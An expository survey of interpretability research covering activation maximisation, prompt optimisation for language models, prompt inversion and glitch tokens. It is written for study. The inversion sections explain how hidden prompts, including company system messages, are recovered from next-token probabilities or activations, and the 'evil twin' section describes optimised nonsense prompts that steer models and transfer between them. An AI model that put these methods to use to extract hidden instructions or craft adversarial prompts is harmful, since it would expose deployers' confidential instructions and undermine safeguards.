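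When a computed picture excites a V4 site as predicted, the model's prediction holds for that site even on a very unusual picture, and something in the picture drives the site. This doesn't show that the network and the brain work in the same way, or that the site detects the whole picture. When people can't recognise a metamer, the layer it came from can't be a full account of how people recognise objects. Feather and colleagues point out that the layer's features may still exist in the brain alongside others. They add that passing the test would prove little, since a network that only copied its input would pass.

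### Testing the differences that a neuron ignores

Researchers can also test predicted metamers on single neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) used Walker's method to compute sets of dissimilar pictures that should all strongly excite the same neuron in a mouse's V1. To test whether these pictures work only because they are all close to the neuron's best picture, the researchers also made control pictures by changing that picture in random directions. They kept each control closer to it, pixel by pixel, than any of the computed pictures were.

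When the mice saw both kinds of picture, the controls drew on average only 55% of the response that the computed pictures did. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports the same pattern for natural image patches chosen for their closeness to the best picture. The network had therefore learned something true about which changes these neurons tolerate. The difference was significant in only 20.8% of individual neurons after correction for the number of tests. The result doesn't conflict with Feather's, because a mouse could still distinguish the pictures with its other neurons.

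People may each have metamers that look like noise to everyone else, in which case the networks would be less unusual than they seem. Feather and colleagues couldn't test this directly, because computing a person's metamers would require access to the activity and connections of that person's brain. *MAME* instead uses people's perceptual judgements to guide a search for metamers. Feather and colleagues argue that a system that recognises things need not have metamers that others can't recognise, because changes in training and design made the networks' metamers considerably easier for people and other networks to recognise.

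## Language models searched backwards, from answer to prompt

Activation maximisation works on pictures because any pixel can become slightly brighter. A prompt can't be changed gradually in this way, because it consists of tokens from a fixed list, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of OpenAI's earlier language models, share a list of 50,257 tokens, which gives more than $10^{56}$ possible twelve-token prompts, far too many to try. A researcher looking for the prompt that best produces a given answer therefore needs a substitute for gradual changes.

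### Searching between the tokens

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2. These numbers can change gradually, so a search can adjust them to make a chosen answer more likely. But the search will nearly always end at a point between tokens, which corresponds to no text, and rounding to the nearest token can undo the gain. Suppose an embedding were a single number, with "cat" at 0, "dog" at 1 and "horse" at 3, and the search found that the chosen answer was most likely at 1.4. The nearest token is "dog", but if the answer's probability drops steeply below 1.4 and slowly above it, "horse" would be the better choice.

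Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, dealt with this by keeping the search close to real tokens. They penalised the distance between each embedding and the nearest real token, and also moved the embeddings onto those tokens during the search, as Schulz and Fallows explain in *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025). This works only because tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins checked this by sorting the tokens into clusters, and found some very odd tokens in the process.

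Rumbelow and Watkins called the method prompt generation and hoped to use it as others had used feature visualisation. The prompts that make a word most likely might show what a language model associates with it. They attributed the best prompts for "girl" to the lamentable state of the internet.

That remark draws a conclusion about the model, and then about its training data, from a prompt, and the same doubts apply as with the dumbbell's arm. The penalty, the rounding and the starting point all affect which prompt the search finds, and the paper reports no comparison run on a model with random weights. The paper also proposes using the method to find good prompts automatically. This use needs no theory of what the model has learned, because anyone can run the prompt and see whether it works.

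Schulz and Fallows later searched for a label instead of a prompt. Given a feature active on only some words in a text, they looked for the token that best described the pattern. They asked the language model Llama 3 whether each word was an example of the candidate label, and adjusted the label until the model's answers matched the feature. During the search the label was a mixture of tokens, and a penalty pushed the mixture towards a single token.

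The researchers had made up the features, so they knew the right labels. For a feature active on animals, the search settled on "animal" after about 500 steps. For one active on Chinese text, it found the Chinese word for "Chinese", although the rest of the prompt was in English. For palindromes it found "a", because Llama 3 couldn't recognise palindromes even with the correct label. The researchers had to adjust the settings from case to case, which is easier when you already know the right label.

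### Trading activation against fluency

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used real text at every step of their search. The search starts with random prompts of twelve tokens. For each position, the program uses the gradient to estimate roughly how much every other token in the vocabulary would raise the score, and keeps the 512 most promising. It makes new prompts by swapping in one of these tokens at random, then runs the model on each new prompt to get its true score, so a bad estimate only wastes time.

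A search for activation alone produces gibberish, so they added a prior that favours natural text. The search tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t), \qquad C(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation that the prompt $t$ produces, and $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The cross-entropy, $C$, is high when the model gives many of the prompt's tokens low probabilities. If a prompt has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, $C$ is about 1.39. Researchers often report the perplexity, $e^C$, instead. In this example it is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

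The weight $\lambda$ sets how much naturalness counts. Nobody knows the best value in advance, so the program uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keeps the best prompt for each. Every round tests 256 new prompts, and a full run has 300 rounds. The user gets a list that ranges from fairly natural prompts with moderate activation to strange ones with high activation.

Thompson and colleagues tried this on Pythia-12B, an open language model, which they also used to measure fluency. In one test they searched for prompts that would make "dog" the next word, banning "dog" from the prompts because the search often repeated it. After one prompt, which ended "those that can quickly startle a", "dog" was not the most likely next word. It became the most likely when the search changed "a" to "your", but the prompt became slightly less natural, with its perplexity rising from 72 to 91. Further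 along the list, the prompts began with "canine" and made less and less sense.

Their most detailed example is a single neuron in an early layer of Pythia. Twelve tokens of Pythia's training text have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, and values up to about 6 are still normal.

| Prompt found by the search | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
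| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Select Correspond with Source ( For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| appellees were each individually operated - example fo ple, | 8.45 | 6.96 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

The natural prompts suggest that the neuron responds to "for example", which a researcher could also have learned from ordinary text. The stranger prompts show that it also responds to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo", and often responds more when a prompt crowds several such expressions together. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. A researcher would be unlikely to infer this from ordinary text, since people seldom write "ie for example". Their explanation remains a hypothesis, which they didn't test by examining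 the units that feed into the neuron.

The name "example" neuron fits only the top of the neuron's range. Many unrelated prompts produce activations of up to about 5, and only above that level does the neuron respond mainly to phrases about examples. Geirhos and colleagues' theorem concerns this difference between a neuron's behavior at extreme activations and its behavior at the rest. A single search could also have missed the pattern. In sixty runs from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so the worst run never reached the level at which the neuron is selective. Another neuron showed no clear pattern even at its highest activations, responding to "nodal" and "modules", to numbered lists, and to the word "depending".

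They also compared the search with scanning the training text. For the "example" neuron, the search found prompts about as natural as ordinary text, with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best passages in a sample of 500 million tokens. They then tried random directions, each a weighted combination of all the activations in a layer. The search did much better than scanning when any prompt was allowed, but slightly worse than scanning 100 million tokens when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. Its main advantage is therefore in finding text that people don't normally write, which is more useful for learning how a model behaves on unusual inputs than for explaining what a neuron does most of the time.

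Neurons are hard to label partly because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Thompson and colleagues suggested searching for prompts that activate these features, and other researchers have since done so with GPT-2 and a small version of Google's Gemma. The prompts mostly fitted the meanings suggested by the ordinary text that activated the features most strongly. For a GPT-2 feature that responds to legalisation, the first run found a fairly readable prompt that activated it more strongly than anything in three million tokens of text. One Gemma feature had seemed to be about prohibitions, but its prompts were mostly about meetings, which cast doubt on the label.

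The fluency penalty also unintentionally made many of these prompts begin with fragments such as "increa" and "secon", to which Gemma happened to assign a high probability at the very start of a text. The researchers removed them by placing a fixed opening before the prompt. Someone who didn't know about the penalty might have thought the fragments were part of what the feature detects.

### Prompts that work but look meaningless

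If the search has no fluency penalty, it can find strings of apparent nonsense that affect a model much as a sensible prompt does. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models* describes how its researchers found such strings, which they call evil twins. They begin with a readable prompt $p^*$ and have the model write many continuations $c_1, \ldots, c_n$. They then search for another prompt $p$, one token at a time, that makes the same continuations as likely as possible. The distance between the two prompts is

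$$D(p^*, p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\ln P(c_i \mid p^*) - \ln P(c_i \mid p)\right]$$

If a continuation has a probability of 0.02 after the original prompt and 0.01 after the twin, it adds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the sum. A perfect twin would have a distance of 0.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made hundreds of twins for each of 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They stopped a search once the distance fell to 5, and kept twins with a distance of up to 10. At a distance of 5, a continuation is typically about 150 times less likely after the twin than after the original, but the difference per token is small when the continuation is long.

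Many ordinary tokens are fragments of words, so the researchers also trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words, which made its twins easier to read. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom" and went on in the same way up to a full stop. For Pythia, a request for the web address of a book recommendation site had a twin that contained "books" and "gateway URL". Some twins that look meaningless therefore keep a few words from the original, or similar words.

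To find out which tokens matter, Melamed and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. One token usually had far more effect than the others, and it was most often a punctuation mark near the end. Nouns were the largest group overall. Natural prompts showed the same pattern as nonsense ones. The full stop in the sentence about Tom had an influence of 14.8, against 7.65 for "Tom" and 2.13 for "played".

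The clearer difference was that, for the two models whose training text Melamed and colleagues could examine, the twins used rarer tokens than the originals did. They suggest that the search may favour tokens that were rare in the model's training text because these give the search a stronger signal. If so, the rare tokens reflect how the search works and may contribute little to the meaning the model extracts.

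They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to separate twins from originals using the activations at the last token. It was highly accurate even when it could use only a few units. As expected, accuracy was close to chance when separating one set of natural prompts from another. Surprisingly, it was also close to chance when separating natural prompts from random ones, so the classifier was not simply detecting disorder.

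This accuracy in identifying twins from their activations could mean that the model processes nonsense through special units. To check, Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive units to zero and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. This changed more of the tokens than zeroing random units did, but in most layers it affected the originals about as much as the twins. The twins therefore don't seem to depend on those units more than natural prompts do.

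They also converted each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. In models trained to follow instructions, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle, and converged in the last few. In models without that training, the predictions differed more from the start but also converged at the end.

Like the adversarial patterns that classifiers and CLIP score highly, these prompts are mostly noise to people but have a definite effect on the model. They often work on other models too.

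### Recovering the prompt that somebody used

In all these searches, any prompt that produces the desired output counts as a success. Recovering the prompt that somebody typed is a different problem, because only one answer is right. Researchers call both problems inversion, so they are easy to confuse. *PTP* (2026), for example, has "prompt reconstruction" in its title, but its formal definition accepts any prompt that could have led to the observed response. It trains a second model on text in reverse order to predict the previous token instead of the next one, then fine-tunes it on pairs of prompts and responses.

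The exact wording of a prompt is often much easier to recover from a model's next-token probabilities than from its written response. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave hidden prompts to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and recorded the probabilities of all 32,000 tokens that might come next. They trained another language model to reconstruct the prompts from these probabilities, using a collection of 2.33 million prompts. It exactly recovered 27% of new prompts from the same collection, and 23% when the target was the chat version of Llama 2. A model trained to work from the written response alone recovered none exactly.

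It did worse on other kinds of prompts. With the basic Llama 2, it recovered 10.5% of requests for computer code and 6.3% of prompts from a set of conversations. One prompt it got wrong asked whether John Steinbeck had won the Nobel Prize in 1937, the year *Of Mice and Men* came out. The reconstruction asked whether *The Catcher in the Rye*, by J. D. Salinger, had won the Pulitzer Prize in 1951. It kept the form of the question but named the wrong book, although 1951 is the correct year for Salinger's novel.

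Morris and colleagues found that the probabilities favoured neither title. The second model must have filled the gap with something it had learned elsewhere, much as a generator trained on photographs can add an arm that the classifier did not require. A fluent reconstruction can therefore be wrong about the details a reader most wants, such as names.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the probabilities from many steps of the response instead of just the first. Storing them all would take a great deal of space, but most of the numbers are redundant. A language model computes its probabilities from a much shorter list of activations, $h$. GPT-3.5, for instance, has about 100,000 tokens, but its list has only an estimated 4,600 numbers. Each token $i$ has a fixed list of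 weights $w_i$, and its score is $w_i \cdot h$. The softmax formula divides all the exponentials by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens:

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i - w_j)\cdot h$$

Each ratio gives a linear equation in $h$. If $h$ has 4,600 numbers, about 4,600 independent ratios contain all the information in the full list of 100,000 probabilities.

The table gives the share of prompts recovered exactly.

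| Hidden prompts | Llama 2 Chat, best earlier method | Llama 2 Chat, Nazir and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in training | 23% | 51% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 60% | 22% |
| Conversations | 7% | 13% | 5% |

The figures for Llama 3 come from a version trained on 16 steps of each response and tested on 32. With the same settings, the figures for Llama 2 Chat were 45%, 57% and 10%, so the newer model was harder to invert. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained more thoroughly to follow instructions.

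Later steps help partly because models tend to echo their prompts. In one example, the method assigned a high probability to "afraid" being in the prompt once the response had reached "fear". Other words became recoverable even though nothing similar had appeared in the response.

The method did much worse on system messages, the standing instructions that a company puts before a user's text. On a scale where 100 means all the tokens match, it scored 38 and 34 on two sets of system messages, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts. It also transferred poorly to another company's model. A version trained on Llama 2 scored 38 on Mistral, while an earlier method that reads only the text of responses scored 61. The second model had evidently learned a lot about the peculiarities of Llama 2's probabilities, which didn't help with a different model.

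### Different prompts, different internal states

Someone with access to the activations inside a model can do even better. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states. They also ran 100 prompts of 20 tokens each through GPT-2 and recovered every token from the activations in a single layer. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens, which a method that filled gaps with plausible text would have failed to recover.

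For comparison, they also ran the other kind of search, which uses gradients to find a prompt that works. It took over an hour and a half per prompt and recovered none of them, while their own algorithm took 28 seconds on average. Their algorithm also recovered 10-token prompts from compressed versions of Mistral and Llama 3.1, which store weights at very low precision.

The proof considers which weights would give two different prompts the same final state. Suppose a model had only two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the difference between the two states were $a - 2b$. The states would be the same only when $a = 2b$, which is a line in the plane of possible weights. A point chosen at random from the plane has zero probability of falling on that line. Real models are much more complicated, but their formulas are smooth in a way that leads to the same conclusion. Unless the difference is zero for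 all possible weights, weights chosen at random have zero probability of making it zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out that exception by showing how to choose, for any two different prompts, weights that give them different final states.

Engineers set the weights at random before training, so the model starts outside this thin set. Each training step moves the weights by a smooth rule that can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it onto a thin set, so the prompts stay distinct after any number of steps. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

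*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* states that typical language models are not strictly invertible, because they include operations that give the same result for different inputs. This is compatible with the proof, because the two claims concern different sets of inputs. Squaring, for example, gives the same result for 2 and −2, so it can't be undone in general. But if the only possible inputs are 1, 2.5 and 4, the result always identifies the input. Similarly, prompts correspond to scattered points among all the lists of numbers that could enter the model, and almost surely no two of them end up in the same place. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* acknowledges that models are invertible when one considers only such inputs.

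### Recoverable information and used information

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the last state is a sound foundation for studying what a model computes, because it identifies the whole prompt. They are right that a failed attempt to read something from the state can't mean the information is absent. But the proof also holds for an untrained model with random weights, so the fact that a state identifies its prompt is not evidence of what training has added. Reconstructing photographs from VGG activations had the same limitation, since the randomly weighted networks gave better reconstructions than the trained version.

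A model can also retain information that hardly affects its answers. Suppose the last state is two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and every possible next token's score depends on $x + y/10{,}000$. If replacing "big" with "large" early in the prompt changes only $y$, someone who reads the state can tell which word was there, even though the model will write the same thing either way.

Morris and colleagues took 100 passages from Wikipedia and replaced one word in the first sentence of each with a synonym. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change, at increasing distances from the replaced word. A measure of the difference that gives most weight to likely tokens could fall to zero, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the stored probabilities still showed differences. Much of the trace left by the replaced word was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which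 the model almost never writes. Their method of recovering prompts also relied on such traces, and it worked poorly until they gave it nearly the whole list of probabilities.

A researcher can show that a model uses some piece of information only by changing that information inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Melamed and colleagues did this by setting units to zero. Their classifier had already identified twins from the activations, but only setting the units to zero could test whether the twins depended on them.

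## Glitch tokens: strange answers and their cause

Rumbelow and Watkins came across glitch tokens, tokens that set off strange answers, while checking that tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings, as their prompt search required. They grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that places centres among the points and assigns each point to the nearest centre. To see what a group had in common, they looked up the token closest to its centre. Instead of fitting words, the same few odd strings kept turning up, run after run, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start belongs to the token.)

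Many of these tokens had embeddings among the closest to the average of all 50,257 embeddings, not the closest to zero as the researchers first guessed. Web searches explained little, so the researchers asked ChatGPT about the tokens. It reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182", and it stalled on most of the other strings.

They then asked a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions to repeat the string, wording the request in twelve ways. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0, so that the software should always pick the most probable one. GPT-3 often evaded the request ("I can't hear you") or gave another word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline". It answered "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk", and " guiActiveUn" with "You are a banana" about half the time and "You are not a robot" the other half.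 Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that answers varied even at temperature 0 because several tokens had almost equal scores, so tiny rounding errors decided between them.

To find out how many glitch tokens there were, Rumbelow and Watkins asked GPT-3 to repeat all 50,257 tokens. It managed all but a few thousand. They then had ChatGPT copy those in lists of 50, which left 374 problem cases. They called about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones are mostly pieces of familiar words that seldom occur alone, such as "bsite" and "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "website" and "physics". No sharp line separated the weird tokens from the rest, and Rumbelow and Watkins offered their published list of 141 candidates only as a starting point.

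### Reading meaning into the answers

*The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) follows up on a single glitch token. The token matches the name of Peter K. Todd, a Bitcoin developer, but Watkins stresses that he means the token and not the person. When he added "immediately!" to one of his requests that GPT-3 repeat the token, the model spelled out, letter by letter, "nothing is fair in this world of madness". The same wording produced nothing noteworthy with the other glitch tokens.

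Watkins then asked many other questions about the token, usually collecting 250 answers to each. When he asked which character from the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd", the instruction-tuned GPT-3 answered Satan 75 times and Judas Iscariot 22 times. For *The Lord of the Rings*, it answered Sauron 78 times and Gollum 71 times. Most of the poems it wrote about the token were bleak. Watkins suggested that the token stood for a kind of universal antagonist in two of the three versions of GPT-3 he tested. He thought machine learning theory might explain why the token caused erratic behaviour, but he doubted that it would explain why the behaviour took this form.

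He also asked a later version of GPT-3 what you get when you cross " petertodd" with language, and about 35% of the answers mentioned AI. As controls, he asked the same question with the invented name "petertogg" and with " gmaxwell", a glitch token that matches another Bitcoin developer's name. The figure was about 4% for "petertogg" and 6% for " gmaxwell". So something about the " petertodd" token in particular made the model more likely to mention AI, and neither the question nor the use of a glitch token explains the result.

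A token can shift a model's answers consistently in one direction even if the model never learned a meaning for it. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and among ordinary words the second was low for villains and high for heroes. A token whose embedding never changed in training would keep its starting numbers, say (0.1, −0.2). The model's answers about that token would then all be slightly villainous, although it had never read anything connecting the token with villains. Collecting 250 answers instead of one makes such a tilt easier to see but doesn't show its cause. One way to find the cause would be to retrain the model from different random weights and see whether the tilt returned, but nobody outside OpenAI could do this with GPT-3.

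The tendency also depended on the model version. The earlier version tended to compare " petertodd" to Satan and, among *Star Trek* characters, to the trickster Q. The later one compared it to the priest Melchizedek and the android Data. Watkins attributes the change to additional training that made the model more agreeable. He had also noticed that changing "Please can you" to "Can you please" could produce a completely different answer, so a single answer, however memorable, is weak evidence.

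The model may instead have learned something from a few scattered texts. Watkins tested another glitch token, "Leilan", by having the later version complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times. The word "goddess" appeared in 93% of the completions, and 87% referred to Mesopotamia, although Mesopotamian mythology has no goddess called Leilan. Leilan is a character in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*, but Tell Leilan is also an archaeological site in Syria, and Watkins suspects that the model was trained on texts about the site and the goddesses people worshipped there. This is plausible, but he couldn't check it without the training text.

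### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins had offered a simpler explanation, which they called possible and partial. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is trained separately from the model. OpenAI built GPT-2's list of tokens from text scraped from the web, then trained the GPT models on more carefully selected text. Some strings were common enough in the first collection to get their own tokens but almost absent from the second, so the model had little training on those tokens.

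The usual way to build a tokeniser is byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token until the vocabulary is full. A username that appears tens of thousands of times in one forum can therefore get its own token. Willison suggests in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* that the " davidjl" token comes from the Reddit user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together. When told to repeat the string, GPT-4 wrote "jndl" or "JDL" instead.

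Merging also leaves rarely used tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the program first forms "GoldMagikarp" and later merges it with " Solid". The tokeniser then turns every " SolidGoldMagikarp" into the longer token, so "GoldMagikarp" appears only in the rare text where something else comes before it. Such tokens can be rare in the model's training text even when that text matches the text used to build the tokeniser.

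Direct evidence shows where some of the strings came from. Watkins reports that a reader searched the publicly accessible fifth of the text behind GPT-2's tokeniser and found mangled log files from *Puzzle & Dragons*, which would account for " Leilan". The developers of another model, StarCoder2, published its tokeniser's source text, and Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, traced several of the model's tokens to single documents. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", for example, came from a file of word-game solutions sorted by dialect.

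### Finding rarely trained tokens from the weights

The other half of the explanation, that these tokens rarely appeared in the model's training, is harder to check because most companies don't publish their training text. Land and Bartolo define glitch tokens by their cause, as tokens nearly or entirely absent from the model's training, which makes this half of the explanation true by definition. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* (2023) defines them by their effect, as tokens that cause anomalous output. A researcher has to measure the cause and the effect separately to find out whether the two definitions cover the same tokens.

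Land and Bartolo began with signs that rare tokens should leave in a model's weights. In most models, each token has an input embedding, a list of numbers the model uses when the token occurs in a prompt, and an output embedding, a list it uses to score the token as a possible next token. Training adjusts an input embedding only when its token occurs, but many training programs also shrink all the weights slightly at every step (weight decay). If each step removes a thousandth of every weight, the input embedding of a token that never occurs keeps 37% of its length after 1,000 steps and less than 0.01% after 10,000. A very short input embedding is therefore a sign that the token was rare in training.

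Output embeddings need a different indicator because training adjusts all of them at every step, raising the score of the token that came next and lowering the scores of the others. Suppose the model's final activations are (1, 0.5) at one step and (1, −0.5) at the next, and each time training subtracts a tenth of them from the output embedding of every token that did not come next. The output embedding of a token that came next in neither case moves by (−0.2, 0), because the part the two steps share adds up and the rest cancels out. Over many steps, the output embeddings of all the tokens that never come next drift in the same direction.

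Land and Bartolo found this direction by averaging the output embeddings of known unused tokens, such as placeholders. They then compared each token's output embedding with this average, using 1 minus the cosine similarity, and treated tokens with a result near 0 as suspicious. They used this measure for models that share the same embeddings between input and output, and the length of the input embedding for other models. Neglected tokens would resemble one another on either measure, which may partly explain why the odd strings clustered together. Rumbelow and Watkins admitted that they had no good argument for why the strings would cluster.

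These signs only rank the tokens by suspicion, so Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% with three prompts that make almost any ordinary token easy to predict. One prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, then shows it repeating the token about twenty times. For each prompt, they recorded the highest probability the model gave the token at any of the next three positions. They confirmed a token only if all three results were below 1%. A token with results of 0.3%, 0.1% and 4% would not be confirmed, even though the model would hardly ever repeat it.

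### Checking against real counts

The Allen Institute for AI gave Land and Bartolo the number of times each token had occurred in the training text of its open language model, OLMo. The indicators in the weights correlated closely with these counts, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Of the 993 tokens ranked most suspicious, 175 failed the prompts. When Land and Bartolo tested 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, they found 191 failures, so only 16 were outside the top 993.

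About 18% of the suspected tokens failed the test, compared with 0.03% of the rest. This is good evidence that a model is more likely to fail to repeat a token if it was undertrained on that token. But 818 of the suspected tokens were not confirmed, some perhaps because the test is so strict, so a suspicious embedding doesn't always mean a glitch.

Rare tokens also tend to be odd strings, such as pieces of code or runs of punctuation, which might be hard to repeat regardless of training. We can separate the two explanations by comparing models that use the same tokeniser but learned from different text.

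| Model | Tokeniser | Confirmed, out of those tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-J | GPT-2 | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| Pythia | GPT-NeoX | 14 of 993 |
| OLMo | GPT-NeoX | 175 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokeniser from the same text they used to train the model, and it has very few glitch tokens. OLMo's developers reused that tokeniser but trained on different text, and OLMo has more than ten times as many. The oddness of the strings can't explain this, since the vocabularies are nearly identical, but the models' different sizes and designs may contribute. The pattern is similar for GPT-2's tokeniser. GPT-J and Phi-2 reuse it and have more glitch tokens than GPT-2, which Land and Bartolo attribute to training text that is less like the text used to build the tokeniser.

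Even " SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't a glitch token in every model whose vocabulary includes it. Land and Bartolo confirmed it as one in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2. If the string itself confused language models, or stood for something sinister in all of them, it should have caused failures in GPT-2 too.

### From a neglected token to a particular answer

The mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model is a well-supported explanation of why some tokens fail, but it doesn't explain why one of them produced "distribute" and another an insult. Those answers could come from the model's random starting weights or from the slight influence of a few training texts. Land and Bartolo's test can't show which, because it measures how unlikely the correct token is and ignores what the model writes instead.

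In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used entropy to measure how uncertain a model is about the next token when asked to repeat a token. Entropy is $H = -\sum p \ln p$, where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If two tokens each have a 50% probability, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 99% and the other 1%, it is 0.06. In all ten models they tested, glitch tokens had a higher average entropy than normal ones. This fits the guess that near-ties between tokens made GPT-3's answers vary at temperature 0, though nobody has measured the entropy for those answers.

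Wu and colleagues used entropy to search for glitch tokens. Their program starts from one token, takes the 32 tokens with the most similar embeddings, estimates the entropy of each from the gradient, and tests the eight highest. It then continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. After 2,000 tests, it had found an average of 980 glitch tokens per model, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 93 for an older method based on clusters. One weakness is that a model can also give a wrong answer with low entropy, and the search would tend to reach such tokens late. ChatGPT's reliable "distribute" may well have been such a case.

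In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) found that glitch tokens produced unusual activations in Llama 2's chat version. These differed most from the activations of normal tokens in the later layers, from about the nineteenth of 32. The researchers then adjusted the activations towards the range that normal tokens produce, which repaired about half the glitch tokens on average across five models. This suggests that the unusual activations cause at least some of the failures.

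The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues counted every token that the chat version of Llama 2 failed to repeat exactly after a single request, and found 6,425 among its 32,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 for a model of the same size in the same family. Most of the 6,425 were probably not rare in the training data, so an explanation that works for the 20 may not apply to them.

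### Replacing the token but not the text

If the token causes the strange answers, the same string should cause fewer of them when it is split into different tokens. OpenAI probably tested this by accident when it changed ChatGPT on 14 February 2023. Watkins thinks the tokeniser then began splitting " petertodd" into " pet", "erto" and "dd". ChatGPT had written almost mystical poems about the name before the change, but afterwards it wrote bad verse praising the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd.

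Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) turned this into a repair method in *GlitchPatch*. In one example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library but mistakes "fortawesome", a single token, for a game about building forts. They wanted to fix such errors without changing the model's weights, because companies prefer not to alter a model they have already tested and deployed.

They first tried deleting the merges that create glitch tokens. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, this repaired 41% of the glitch tokens but made 6.5% of the normal ones fail, because the tokeniser needs "rastructure", for instance, to build "Infrastructure". So they left the tokeniser unchanged and replaced the glitch tokens in its output. For each glitch token, their program lists other token sequences that spell the same characters, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tests the top eight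 by asking the model to repeat, spell and measure the string. It keeps the best sequence only if that sequence also passes a separate set of prompts.

On ten open models, this method repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. No normal token got worse, because the program never replaces those. The method can't repair tokens that have no other spelling, which were about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B and mostly very short.

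The repair is stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation, since the text and the weights stay the same and only the choice of tokens changes. But Tang and colleagues call a token a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. Their definition covers 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, while Land and Bartolo's rule typically gave 0.1% to 1%. Between 15% and 29% of Tang and colleagues' glitch tokens failed only at counting. A model can easily miscount the letters of a token it was trained on well, because it receives the token as one unit, and splitting the token into shorter pieces would help even then. The 85% therefore doesn't measure how many failures come from neglect in training.

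### Glitch tokens in current models

A new tokeniser gets rid of old glitch tokens but can introduce others. In 2024 Land and Bartolo found that OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to copy many of the strings they suspected of being glitch tokens. GPT-4o's new tokeniser introduced different ones, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. Strings that caused problems for Anthropic's Claude 2.1 had no effect on Claude 3, which also seems to have a different tokeniser. Mistral's "medium" model couldn't repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2. These failures gave outsiders some evidence about the closed model's origin, consistent with earlier signs that its developers had built it from Llama 2.

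Recent open models still have glitch tokens, at least by the broad definition. Tang and colleagues found 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B and 36,045 in a version of Google's Gemma 4. They took 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three everyday tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text, and completing a name in code. The models failed at least one task for 71% of the tokens.

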